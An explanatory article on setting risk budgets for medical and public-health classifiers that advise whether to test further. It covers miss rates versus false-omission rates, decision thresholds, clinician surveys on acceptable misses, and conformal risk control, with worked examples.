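# Risk budgets for medical and public-health classifiers that advise whether to test further

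## The decision and the error rates that describe it

A risk budget is the highest rate at which a decision rule is allowed to make a particular harmful error. In medicine and public health, people set risk budgets for classifiers. These are computer models that use a person's data to estimate how likely they are to have a disease, then advise either "no action" or "additional testing". The error of most concern is a miss, which occurs when the classifier advises "no action" for someone who has the disease. Some misses are unavoidable unless everybody gets the test, so anyone who builds or approves a classifier has to decide what rate of misses is acceptable, choose a probability cut-off that keeps misses within that limit, and show that the limit will hold for future patients.

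The model takes in what the clinic knows about a patient and returns a score. If the score is at or above a threshold, the advice is to test further; if it is below, the advice is to take no action. A clinician or health service then acts on the advice. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDE-ACS, a model for patients with suspected heart attacks. It combines troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, with age, symptoms and other clinical details into a score from 0 to 100, and classes a heart attack as unlikely when the score is below 3. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers tuberculosis screening in Uganda, where software scored chest X-rays from 0 to 1 and only people with scores above a threshold were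 asked for a sputum sample.

The amount of human judgement between score and action varies widely. CoDE-ACS is meant to support a doctor, who still decides. In Uganda, the score alone determined which of the X-rayed people gave sputum. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) examines breast-screening software that removes images from the radiologist's queue, so that no one reads them. All of these are rule-outs, which are decisions that a person's risk is low enough to need no further test.

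Users can usually change the software's threshold. *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the World Health Organization's rationale for its guideline on tuberculosis software, notes that the share of sick people detected can range from 0 to 100%, depending on the threshold. Sung and colleagues estimated that the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 would detect 79.1% of the tuberculosis cases in their population. Lowering it to 0.1 would raise that to 89.9%, but the share of people without tuberculosis who were spared a sputum test would fall from 94.8% to 83.6%.

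### A running example

Suppose a classifier advises 10,000 patients, and 10% of them have the disease (the prevalence). Its sensitivity is 98%, meaning that 98% of the patients with the disease get the advice "additional testing". Its specificity is 40%, meaning that 40% of the patients without the disease get "no action".

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional testing | 980 | 5,400 | 6,380 |
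| No action | 20 | 3,600 | 3,620 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The classifier rules out 3,620 people, a little over a third, and 20 of them are ill. Whether 20 is a lot depends on the denominator used to calculate the error rate.

The classifier misses 20 of the 1,000 people who have the disease, a miss rate of 2%, which is one minus the sensitivity. Those 20 are 0.55% of the 3,620 people who are advised "no action", and this percentage is the false-omission rate. Its complement is the negative predictive value, the chance that someone the classifier rules out is free of the disease, which here is 99.45%. The positive predictive value, the chance that someone sent for testing has the disease, is 980 out of 6,380, or about 15%. The missed cases make up 0.2% of all 10,000 patients.

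Suppose a hospital's policy is that "the rate of missed disease must not exceed 1%". The classifier meets this limit if the rate is calculated among patients not referred for further testing (the false-omission rate) or among all patients. If it is calculated among patients who have the disease (the miss rate), it is twice the limit. The policy therefore needs to specify the denominator.

The measures can be converted into one another using the prevalence, π, and the share of patients the classifier rules out, r. If the miss rate is m, misses among all patients are πm and the false-omission rate is πm/r. In the example, these are 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and 0.002 / 0.362 ≈ 0.0055.

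Published studies use all of these rates, often under similar names. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) reports "missed diagnoses" as a percentage of the people classed as healthy, which is the false-omission rate. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) limits the false-negative rate, which is the miss rate.

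*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general definition. It assigns a loss to every combination of action and true condition, counts a decision as a violation when its loss reaches a chosen cutoff, and requires the probability of a violation across all patients to stay at or below the risk budget ε. In the paper's two-action chest X-ray version, where the actions are No Action and Additional Testing, any wrong advice is a violation, so sending a healthy person for a test uses as much of the budget as sending a sick person home. By this definition, the running example has an error rate of 54.2%. Nearly all of the errors are needless tests, and the 20 misses can't be inferred from the rate.

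Even a budget that counts only misses protects ill patients only weakly if it is set as a share of all patients. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, a 1% limit allows 100 misses, a tenth of those who are ill. In general, a limit of α among all patients guarantees only that the miss rate is at most α divided by the prevalence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, apply this to a group of lung-cancer patients, 22.8% of whom died within two years. A 10% limit on errors among all patients allows the system to clear up to 44% of those who died.

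Something similar happened in their audit when they adjusted one model's scores to the lower death rate of the new patient group. The overall error rate rose only from 8.3% to 9.0%, but among the patients who died, the share whom the system cleared without human review rose from zero to 39%. The 39% is a rough estimate because the group had only 123 patients and 28 deaths. Whatever the exact figure, the overall error rate changed little because most patients survived and their results dominated the average.

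### How a false-omission rate can be low without any skill

Random guessing gives, on average, a false-omission rate (the share of people ruled out who are ill) equal to the prevalence, so a budget above the prevalence does not require a classifier to do better than guessing. Suppose 0.5% of people are ill and a screening programme rules people out by tossing a coin. On average, 0.5% of those it rules out are ill, which meets a 1% limit, but half of the ill people go undetected. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) uses random prediction as a baseline for judging classifiers, and the same baseline is useful for checking a budget.

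Prevalences that low are ordinary in public health. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, an analysis of Kenya's 2016 national survey, gives 298 confirmed cases among 61,848 people with usable X-rays, just under 0.5%. (Only 14.5% of them had a sputum test, so the true figure may be higher.)

Software with real skill has the same problem. Fan and colleagues discuss a simulation on Norwegian breast-screening records, where radiologists had found cancer at a rate of 0.61%. When software ruled out 70% of the women before any radiologist saw the images, the rate fell to 0.53%. These rates imply that the software missed cancer in about 0.11% of the women it ruled out, which looks excellent, but that it missed about 13% of the cancers the radiologists had found.

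Real rules therefore line up quite differently depending on the measure:

| Rule and patients | Prevalence | Miss rate | False-omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10% | 2% | 0.55% |
| CoDE-ACS, seven outside patient groups (Doudesis and colleagues) | 13% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| CoDE-ACS, development patients with no heart damage on the first blood test (Doudesis and colleagues) | 3% | 9.8% | 0.5% |
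| PERC checklist for clots in the lung (Sanders and colleagues) | 7% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Doctors' judgement, same patients (Sanders and colleagues) | 7% | 29% | 3.0% |
| Tuberculosis software, threshold 0.1, lower assumption (Sung and colleagues) | about 1% | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Tuberculosis software, threshold 0.1, higher assumption (Sung and colleagues) | about 1% | 25.5% | 0.3% |

The heart-attack rows come from one model with one cut-off. Its false-omission rate is about half a percent in both groups, but its miss rate is nearly five times as high in the group where heart attacks are rare. In the outside groups, CoDE-ACS's results are very close to those of the running example, except that it rules out 61% of patients compared with the example's 36%.

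The lung-clot rows differ for another reason. The doctors missed about seven times as many clots as the checklist did, but their false-omission rate is little more than twice as high because they ruled out 67% of the patients and the checklist ruled out only 24%. Ruling out more healthy people can lower a rule's false-omission rate even if the rule finds no more cases.

The Ugandan rows are the most worrying because their miss rate depends so heavily on an assumption. Nobody took sputum from the people who scored below 0.1, so Sung and colleagues had to assume what share of them had tuberculosis. Raising that share from 0.1% to 0.3%, a change few people would notice in a false-omission rate, increases the miss rate from a tenth of all cases to a quarter.

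Prevalence also matters when a classifier moves. Sensitivity and specificity describe the sick and the healthy separately, so a change in the mix of the two need not disturb them. Predictive values do change with the mix. Fan and colleagues give the formula

NPV = Q / (ρ + Q), with Q = (1 − π) / π,

where ρ is the miss rate divided by the specificity. In the running example ρ is 0.05 and Q is 9. Take the same classifier to a clinic with a prevalence of 5% and the false-omission rate drops to 0.26%. At 20% it rises to 1.2%, above the 1% limit, with the software unchanged. This is a realistic range: WHO puts tuberculosis prevalence below 5% where health workers screen the general population and at 10 to 20% among people who come in with symptoms or risk factors. It also warns that sensitivity itself may not carry over, since screening turns up earlier disease that looks different on an X-ray.

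The false-omission rate is still useful, because a person who has just been sent home would want to know it. But a budget stated as a false-omission rate needs the prevalence and the share ruled out beside it, and a limit on the miss rate is much harder to meet by accident. How large the budget should be is a separate question that depends on the harm of a miss and the harm of a test.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

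Statisticians use "calibration" for a property of predicted probabilities. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) defines it as agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event frequencies. For example, among patients the model gives a 10% risk, 10% should have the disease. Calibration in this sense doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every patient in the running example a risk of exactly 10% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose whom to test.

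Elsewhere "calibration" means choosing a threshold, or the data used to choose it. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* uses "calibration set" for labelled cases that developers hold out from training and use to compute a cut-off, and Joshi and colleagues use "calibration data" in the same way. WHO advises "local calibration" of tuberculosis software, by which it means fitting the score threshold to the programme's needs. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) partly explains the overlap, because it treats conformal prediction, a family of methods that set cut-offs from held-out cases, as an alternative definition of calibration.

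A classifier's scores can support a serviceable threshold without being accurate probabilities, because a threshold needs only a score that tends to be higher for sick people than for healthy ones. Sung and colleagues, for example, warn that their X-ray scores are not directly interpretable as probabilities. Of the people tested who scored 0.9 or more, 23.7% had a positive sputum test. A programme could still "calibrate" a threshold on those scores, but from here on, calibration means only agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The threshold-setting sample is the set of labelled cases that developers keep out of training and use to choose the cut-off.

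### Exchangeability

Developers can measure errors only on past patients, so they need an assumption to draw conclusions about the next one. They usually assume exchangeability, which means that future cases and the sample used to set the threshold behave as if they were all drawn in random order from one pool. Under this assumption, developers derive guarantees about thresholds by counting ranks. For example, if 99 past patients and one new patient all have the disease, the new patient's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, ignoring ties, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the lowest.

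The guarantee can hold even with a poor model, though more healthy people will then go for tests. It does require the cases to be interchangeable, and they can fail to be for ordinary reasons. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* describes data sets with several recordings of the same person coughing. Those recordings come from the same throat, through the same microphone, at the same stage of disease. A thousand recordings from a hundred people therefore carry roughly as much information as a hundred cases, and a guarantee that counts them as a thousand will tend to be too optimistic.

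A new hospital, scanner or season can also break the assumption of exchangeability. Li and colleagues assume exchangeability only among patients in the group where the system will be used, not between that group and the patients whose data trained the model. A hospital that follows their example therefore needs its own labelled cases.

### What assurance adds to average accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all advice that is correct, is a poor guide for rule-outs. The running example has an accuracy of 45.8%. A rule that told all 10,000 patients to do nothing would be 90% accurate but miss every case.

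Sensitivity and specificity are better, but a figure from a past study describes only that study. Assurance is a claim about future patients, consisting of a stated limit, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which it holds. In the running example, the claim might be that, on average, no more than 3% of the people with the disease who come to these hospitals will get the advice "no action". The evidence would be a sample with known outcomes, used to set the threshold. The conditions would be that the next patients are exchangeable with that sample and that staff use the classifier in the same way.

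The group over which an error rate is averaged needs as much care as the limit itself, because the rate can meet the limit overall and exceed it for some cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tests software that confirms, from surgical video, that a surgeon has reached a view of the anatomy safe enough to proceed. With false confirmations limited to 10%, the overall rate was between 9.9% and 10.1%, but it was 17 to 21% on videos that experts disagreed about. A stricter statistical version of the overall limit barely helped, because it still controlled an average over easy and hard videos together. Setting a separate limit for the disputed videos lowered their error rate, but the software then confirmed far fewer safe views in time. For one of the scoring models, the share confirmed in time fell from 33% to 11%.

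## Deciding how many missed cases are acceptable

People set a risk budget by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a needless test, asking clinicians how many misses they would tolerate, copying the rate at which current care misses cases, or tying it to how common the disease is. For suspected heart attacks, these methods have produced figures from 0.01% to 5%. The figures vary partly because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable and partly because they use different denominators.

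### Weighing a miss against a needless test

The calculation comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which divides patients by their probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat patients below a lower threshold, should treat those above an upper threshold without testing, and should test those in between and base treatment on the result. A rule-out depends only on the lower threshold, called the test threshold.

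A test is useful only if it can change the treatment. In an example from National Academies Press, a patient's probability of heart disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who treats everyone with a probability above 50% would treat this patient either way, so the test adds risk and expense without benefit.

Suppose a patient has probability p of being ill. Testing does good if the patient is ill and the test detects it, which is worth p × sensitivity × treatment benefit. It does harm if the patient is healthy and the test is wrongly positive, which costs (1 − p) × false-positive rate × treatment harm. The test's own harm falls on everyone who has it. Setting the good equal to the total harm and solving for p gives

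test threshold = (false-positive rate × treatment harm + test harm) / (false-positive rate × treatment harm + sensitivity × treatment benefit).

Suppose a test has a false-positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 95%. Treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm, treating an ill person does 10 units of good, and the test itself does 0.1 units of harm. The threshold is then (0.1 × 1 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.95 × 10) = 0.2 / 9.6, or about 2.1%. The units can be deaths or years of healthy life, since only the ratios between the harms and the benefit matter.

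The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives a version of the formula for a test with no direct risk to the patient, which halves the threshold in this example to 1.0%. Tripling the test's harm to 0.3 instead raises the threshold to 4.2%.

*Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* (Kline, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to set a test threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. It compared two ways of finding patients below that threshold among 7,059 people assessed in emergency departments. One matched each patient to earlier patients with the same eight characteristics. It put 1,670 people below 2%, of whom 28 (1.7%) had the syndrome within 30 days. The other, an established regression equation, put only 244 people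 below 2%, of whom 4 (1.6%) had it. The false-omission rates are almost equal, but the matching method missed 4.7% of all cases and the equation missed only 0.7%, because it left nearly everyone to be tested.

A test threshold applies to each patient separately, whereas a false-omission rate is an average over everyone ruled out, so a threshold isn't itself a risk budget, though people often use it as one. If half of the people ruled out have a 0.5% risk and the other half a 3.5% risk, the false-omission rate is 2%, but under a 2% threshold doctors should test the second half. A rule that applies this threshold to each patient should therefore have a false-omission rate clearly below 2%. The 1.7% in the matched group is close enough to 2% to suggest that the matched probabilities were somewhat too low.

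*The threshold model revisited* raises two standing objections to the method. The original model does not explicitly include the decision-maker's own values, and it counts harm twice when the definition of the disease already includes its outcomes. The second objection seems to apply to acute coronary syndrome as Kline and colleagues defined it, because their definition included any death within 30 days.

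### Net benefit and decision curves

Every threshold for further testing implies how many needless tests are as bad as one missed case. If 50 people each have exactly a 2% risk, testing all of them finds one case on average, and the other 49 tests are needless. A doctor who sets the threshold at 2% considers those 50 tests only just worthwhile, and so treats one missed case as equal to 49 needless tests. At a threshold of 1% the ratio is 99 to one, and at 0.1% it is 999 to one.

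Net benefit uses this ratio to put both errors on one scale. With t as the threshold and n as the number of patients,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

In the running example, with t at 2%, the classifier detects 980 cases and leads to 5,400 needless tests, for a net benefit of 980 − 5,400/49, or about 870 per 10,000 patients. Testing everyone has a net benefit of 1,000 − 9,000/49, or about 816, and testing no one has a net benefit of zero. The classifier does better than testing everyone because it misses only 20 cases while avoiding 3,600 needless tests, which are equivalent to about 73 missed cases.

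A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the classifier's net benefit beside those of testing everyone and testing no one. In the running example, the classifier is the best of the three at any threshold between 0.55%, its false-omission rate, and about 15%, its positive predictive value. Someone who considers a miss worse than 180 needless tests should test everyone rather than use this classifier at its present cut-off. The curve is useful in practice mainly because it lets people who disagree about whether the right threshold is 1% or 3% still agree to use the classifier. When there are more than two actions, or when some misses are worse than others, developers need a full table of losses instead of a single ratio.

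### What clinicians say they would accept

Asking doctors what miss rate they would accept avoids having to put numbers on harm. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, ran the survey that later ones copied. It covered chest-pain patients soon after they leave the emergency department, so the denominator is people sent home. A major adverse cardiac event usually means death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen the heart's arteries. *The approach to patients with possible cardiac chest pain* cites a large survey of emergency physicians, apparently this one, to support a target below 1% at 30 days.

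Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, asked people at a 2018 emergency-medicine conference the same question. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated it at the 2021 conference. Between the two surveys, the American College of Emergency Physicians published a policy that called a miss rate of 1 to 2% acceptable, but the repeat survey found no sign that the policy had changed respondents' views. An older survey, described in MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*, found more tolerance among experienced physicians at two Boston hospitals. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, emailed 1,000 Dutch GPs and got 313 complete answers.

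| Survey | Respondents | Acceptable rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinstock and colleagues | 509 of 1,391 attendees | 47% would accept only 0.01–0.1%; 29% would accept 1–2% | Patients sent home |
| Samuels and colleagues | 126; 2,187 people attended online | 50% would accept only 0.01–0.1%; 31% would accept 1–2% | Patients sent home |
| MDedge | Emergency physicians at two Boston hospitals | 1–5%; a narrow majority said 1–2% | Unclear: "erroneous discharge" of chest-pain patients |
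| Harskamp and colleagues | 313 GPs | About 70% chose a maximum between 0.1% and 1.0% | Patients without typical symptoms |

None of these surveys clearly asked about the miss rate, but readers interpret the answers as miss rates. *Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a review for emergency clinicians, takes a miss rate below 1% to mean both a sensitivity near 99% and a negative predictive value above 99%. The running example has a negative predictive value above 99%, but its sensitivity is not near 99%.

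Weinstock and colleagues run into a similar problem when they challenge an often-quoted figure of 2% for missed heart attacks. They recalculate it as 0.17%, or 19 missed heart attacks among 10,689 patients. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* gives the American figure as 2.1% of patients who had heart attacks, and the Canadian figure as 4.6%. The 2% and the 0.17% can both be right, because the first is a share of patients who had heart attacks and the second is a share of all 10,689 patients.

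The answers also depend on what counts as an event. Samuels and colleagues note that 58% of the events in one large study of chest-pain patients were procedures to reopen arteries, not deaths or heart attacks. A clinician who imagines a death when reading the question will pick a lower number than one who imagines a planned procedure. Samuels and colleagues also suspect that the word "missed" makes people think of lawsuits.

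Fear of lawsuits probably lowers the stated limits. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), physicians said that in 29% of cases they would not have admitted the patient if there had been an agreed miss rate of 1 to 2%. A stated limit of 0.01% may therefore reflect a doctor's fears as much as what is good for patients.

Harskamp and colleagues also asked the GPs how many needless referrals they would accept for each case of acute coronary syndrome. Three-quarters would accept at most 50, and the most common answer was 10 to 25. The researchers doubt that GPs can meet both of their targets by clinical judgement alone, and estimate that GPs would have to refer virtually everyone to keep the miss rate below 1%.

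The referral ratio is hard to use as a limit, though, because it is an average over all referrals. About 5% of acute chest-pain patients in general practice have the syndrome, and at that prevalence even referring everyone produces only 19 needless referrals per case. If the GPs meant the ratio to apply to the lowest-risk patient they refer, 50 to one corresponds to a test threshold of about 2%, much higher than the 0.1 to 1.0% most gave as their maximum risk. A better survey would ask how many extra referrals GPs would accept to find one more case.

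Opinion surveys show whether clinicians are likely to follow a rule. If half of a hospital's emergency doctors won't send home anyone with a risk above 0.1%, a classifier built around a 2% threshold will have little effect there. But the surveys are weak evidence of what the limit should be, because the samples are small and self-selected, and none of the respondents were patients.

### Using current care as the yardstick

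Another approach is to require only that the classifier does better than doctors do now. Harrison, Favot and colleagues (2022), in *Point‐of‐care echocardiography of the right heart improves acute heart failure risk stratification*, chose it because there was no agreed acceptable miss rate for acute heart failure. In their two combined groups, totalling 341 patients, 8.3% of those whom emergency doctors had sent home had a serious event within 30 days. They then tested their model at risk cut-offs from 8% down to 3%, reasoning that most doctors would see some use in a model that misses fewer events than they do.

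The model added an ultrasound measurement of the heart to an existing risk score. At the 8% cut-off, this correctly moved another 32% of event-free patients into the low-risk class, and at 4% it moved 15%, with no additional missed events. But only 16 of the 84 patients had an event, so this is not strong evidence that the model misses no more events than the existing score.

A benchmark like this is easy to explain, and it stops people from demanding more of software than of doctors. But it also carries over the flaws of current care. Harrison and colleagues point out that event rates among discharged heart-failure patients are far above what emergency physicians consider acceptable. A limit just under 8.3% would preserve a standard that few of those physicians would accept.

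Outcomes under current care also vary a great deal. In *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management*, 0.20% of 12,853 chest-pain visits that ended in discharge after short observation were followed by a cardiac event within 30 days. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, the rate among 926 discharged patients was 2.2%. Part of the gap comes from how the studies define a cardiac event, since counting only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures lowers the second rate to 0.5%.

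The HEART score, which gives points for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, shows how much the local benchmark can matter. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* cites an event rate of 1.6% among low-scoring patients in a review of more than 11,000 people. In the comparison with usual care, 5.2% of the low-scoring patients had events. Most of those events occurred in 123 people whom doctors had kept in hospital despite their low scores. The doctors had evidently noticed something the score leaves out, so a hospital that relied on the 1.6% would have replaced their judgement with a worse rule.

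### Net misses in breast screening

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compares software with current care case by case. It uses 114,229 past screening mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, to calculate what would have happened if a model called Mirai had removed the low-scoring images before a radiologist saw them.

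The first cut-off maximises Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). It rules out 85,220 exams, about 75% of the workload. Those exams include 223 cancers, or 0.26% of the exams ruled out but about 26% of all the cancers.

Bernstein and colleagues call this cut-off mathematically optimal, but it implies a trade-off between harms that nobody chose. Youden's J gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and one of specificity. With 113,365 cancer-free exams and 864 cancers, this treats one missed cancer as being as bad as about 131 needless readings. In general, maximising J amounts to setting the test threshold equal to the prevalence, however dangerous the disease is to miss.

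The second cut-off aims for no net increase in missed cancers. Radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223 cancers that the software ruled out at the Youden cut-off, so using the software would have added 141 missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues subtract from these the cancers that radiologists might newly find because they have fewer images to read and a higher proportion of those images show cancer. If radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining images, the net increase in missed cancers at the Youden cut-off would be 121.

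Lowering the cut-off score from 0.20 to 0.05 brings the net loss to zero under the same assumption. The software then rules out 41,127 exams, or 36% of the workload. These include 49 cancers, 30 of which radiologists had caught.

Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is hypothetical, and the result depends on it. If radiologists found only 10% of their earlier misses, the lower cut-off would cause about 17 extra missed cancers, and if they found none, it would cause 30. If they found 70%, the software could rule out 53% of exams without a net increase in missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the percentage by having radiologists read the same images with and without the software. Screening trials can also provide evidence on whether radiologists improve.

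Even if the true net loss were zero, some women would be worse off. Thirty women whose cancers radiologists had found would go undiagnosed at that screening, while other women would benefit. A programme may decide this is fair, since nobody knows in advance who will be in which group, but it should make that decision openly.

### Limits that change with prevalence

If a classifier's specificity is 40%, a 1% limit on its false-omission rate allows it to miss up to 40% of ill people at 1% prevalence, but only 1.6% at 20% prevalence.

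The International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis has a standard for studies of ways to rule out venous thromboembolism, meaning blood clots in the deep veins or the lungs. These studies count how many people develop a clot in the three months after doctors decide they don't have one. The society allows a higher rate in studies where clots are more common, because even good imaging leaves more clots undetected in such a group. Under a fixed limit, a sound strategy could fail in one hospital while a poor one passed in another.

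A prevalence-dependent limit makes studies easier to compare, but it's harder to justify to a patient. Someone sent home with a 2% risk of a clot faces the same danger and has the same test threshold whether the hospital sees many clots or few. The limit is best understood as a standard for what a good strategy can achieve, and whether that is safe enough still depends on the harms.

### A fixed cap or the least total harm

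There are two kinds of rule for setting a budget. One is a fixed cap, which limits the miss rate to a stated maximum, however many extra tests that requires. Regulators' minimum performance figures are caps of this kind. The other is to choose the cut-off with the lowest expected harm from misses and needless tests combined, and accept whatever miss rate results.

The two can disagree even on a small data set. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* (Harskamp, Kleton and colleagues, 2021) followed 664 chest-pain patients at a Dutch out-of-hours clinic, 32 of whom had a major cardiac event within six weeks. It compared the GPs' actual referrals with a score that includes the GP's sense of alarm. The last column below gives the total harm, counting each needless referral as 1 and each miss as 49.

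| Rule | Referred | Missed | Miss rate | False-omission rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPs' own judgement | 157 | 6 | 19% | 1.2% | 425 |
| Refer at 4 points or more | 186 | 3 | 9% | 0.6% | 304 |
| Refer at 3 points or more | 293 | 1 | 3% | 0.3% | 311 |
| Refer at 2 points or more | 388 | 1 | 3% | 0.4% | 406 |
| Refer at 1 point or more | 523 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 491 |

A 1% cap on the false-omission rate permits a cut-off of 4 points, which also has the lowest total harm by a small margin. A 5% cap on the miss rate requires 3 points. A 1% cap on the miss rate requires 1 point, which would find one more case than the 3-point cut-off but add 229 needless referrals. If a miss counts as 99 needless referrals instead of 49, the 3-point cut-off has the lowest total harm. At 999, which matches the lowest limit that many of the surveyed GPs chose, referring 79% of patients does. With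 only 32 events, one or two different outcomes would change these rankings.

Supporters of using expected harm argue that a cap ignores the harm testing does. For chest pain, additional testing often means a hospital stay. Weinstock and colleagues list blood clots, pneumonia, falls, delirium and false-positive results among the dangers of a stay, and cite an estimate that preventable harm contributes to the death of one in 164 admitted patients. If doctors admitted 1,000 people with a 0.1% risk to catch a single cardiac event, that estimate would imply about six such deaths. The estimate is for hospital patients in general, many of them very ill, so it surely overstates the danger to a mostly healthy group, but even a tenth of that death rate would make the admissions hard to defend.

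Other tests cause other harms. CT scans expose people to radiation, and sensitive imaging leads to overdiagnosis, in which doctors find and treat a disease that would never have troubled the patient. Needless tests also lengthen the queue, which delays diagnosis for people who are ill. In the mammography data, using the software to rule out exams at the Youden cut-off would have spared 5,803 cancer-free women a recall. Testing also uses money that a health service could spend on other patients. *Utility of the history and physical examination* puts the cost of admitting American patients with chest pain at $11.5 billion in 2011.

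The argument for a cap on missed cases is that people cannot agree on how to weigh the outcomes. Bernstein and colleagues reject expected utility, which Fan and colleagues had proposed for rule-out software, because the relative values are difficult to define and harder to justify economically or ethically. A cap is also simple to audit, and it protects the minority of patients who are ill. In an expected-utility calculation where 99% of patients are healthy, small savings for each of them can add up to more than the harm to the few who are ill.

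The objection about weights also applies to caps, since any cap implies a weight. Insisting on zero misses in the Dutch clinic implicitly treats catching the last case as worth at least 229 needless referrals. It therefore makes sense to calculate the cut-off from a stated exchange rate first, then check the resulting miss rate. If the miss rate is intolerable, the people responsible have probably understated the harm of a miss and should revise the exchange rate. A cap is still useful as a safeguard against errors in the inputs.

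### Who should choose

Mostly clinicians and developers now decide how many missed cases are acceptable, and their interests differ from those of patients. A doctor may be sued for missing a heart attack but rarely for an unnecessary admission, and the patient bears the risks of the hospital stay. Harskamp and colleagues write in their survey that science cannot settle the ratio of referrals to missed cases, and they call for a discussion beyond medicine. They did not involve patients in the survey because it was about GPs' attitudes. Bernstein and colleagues likewise leave the limit to a policy decision based on patients' preferences, the law, staffing and the institution's tolerance for risk.

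When a doctor talks to each patient, the patient can help decide how much risk to accept. Weinstock and colleagues recommend shared decision-making, in which the doctor explains the remaining risk and the two decide together whether to test further. Two patients with the same 1% risk can then reasonably choose differently, for example because one dreads hospitals and the other dreads a heart attack. But when software removes mammograms before anyone reads them, one cut-off applies to every woman in the programme, so patients can influence it only if the programme consults them before setting it.

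## Setting the threshold so that the budget holds

Once a hospital has a risk budget, developers need a threshold that keeps the error rate within it for future patients as well as past ones. Conformal risk control finds one by counting errors in the threshold-setting sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the limit then holds on average for any model, good or bad, provided future patients are exchangeable with the sample. The procedure has four steps:

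1. Run the model on n labelled cases that it has never seen.
2. Try each possible threshold and count the violations it would cause in those cases.
3. Add one to each count and divide by n + 1.
4. Keep the least restrictive threshold (the one that sends the fewest people for testing) whose result is at or below the budget ε.

With 999 cases and a budget of 2%, a threshold can cause at most 19 violations and stay within the budget, because (19 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 2%. A threshold that causes 20 fails, because (20 + 1)/1,000 is 2.1%.

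If the 999 cases are patients of every kind and a violation is a miss, this budget limits misses only as a share of all patients. To limit the miss rate, developers follow the same steps using only patients who have the disease. With 199 such patients and a budget of 1%, the threshold may miss one. Suppose the candidates look like this:

| Test anyone scoring at least | Ill patients missed, out of 199 | (Misses + 1) / 200 | Within 1%? |
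|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 2.5% | No |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1.5% | No |
| 0.03 | 1 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.5% | Yes |

The developers would choose 0.03. A cut-off of 0.02 also passes, but it would send more healthy people for tests.

If no threshold passes, the method uses the most cautious setting, which here means testing everyone. This always happens with a 1% budget and fewer than 99 ill patients, since even zero misses among 98 gives 1/99, just over 1%. Where 0.5% of people are ill, as in Kenya's tuberculosis survey, developers would have to establish the true disease status of about 20,000 people to find 99 who are ill.

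Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of polyps in the gut, with a budget of 10%. The loss for each image was the share of the polyp's pixels that the software missed, so the method also works for errors that can be partial. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, measured the loss on 781 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have gone over 10%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the expected loss as an average over possible threshold-setting samples as well as over new patients. Developers who want a limit that holds for nearly every threshold-setting sample need a stricter method.

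### Why the count includes one extra violation

Suppose developers have nine ill patients and set the cut-off at the lowest of their nine scores, so the classifier misses none of them. If the next ill patient is exchangeable with these nine, that patient has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring lowest of all ten and being missed. The observed miss rate is zero, but the expected miss rate is (0 + 1)/10, or 10%.

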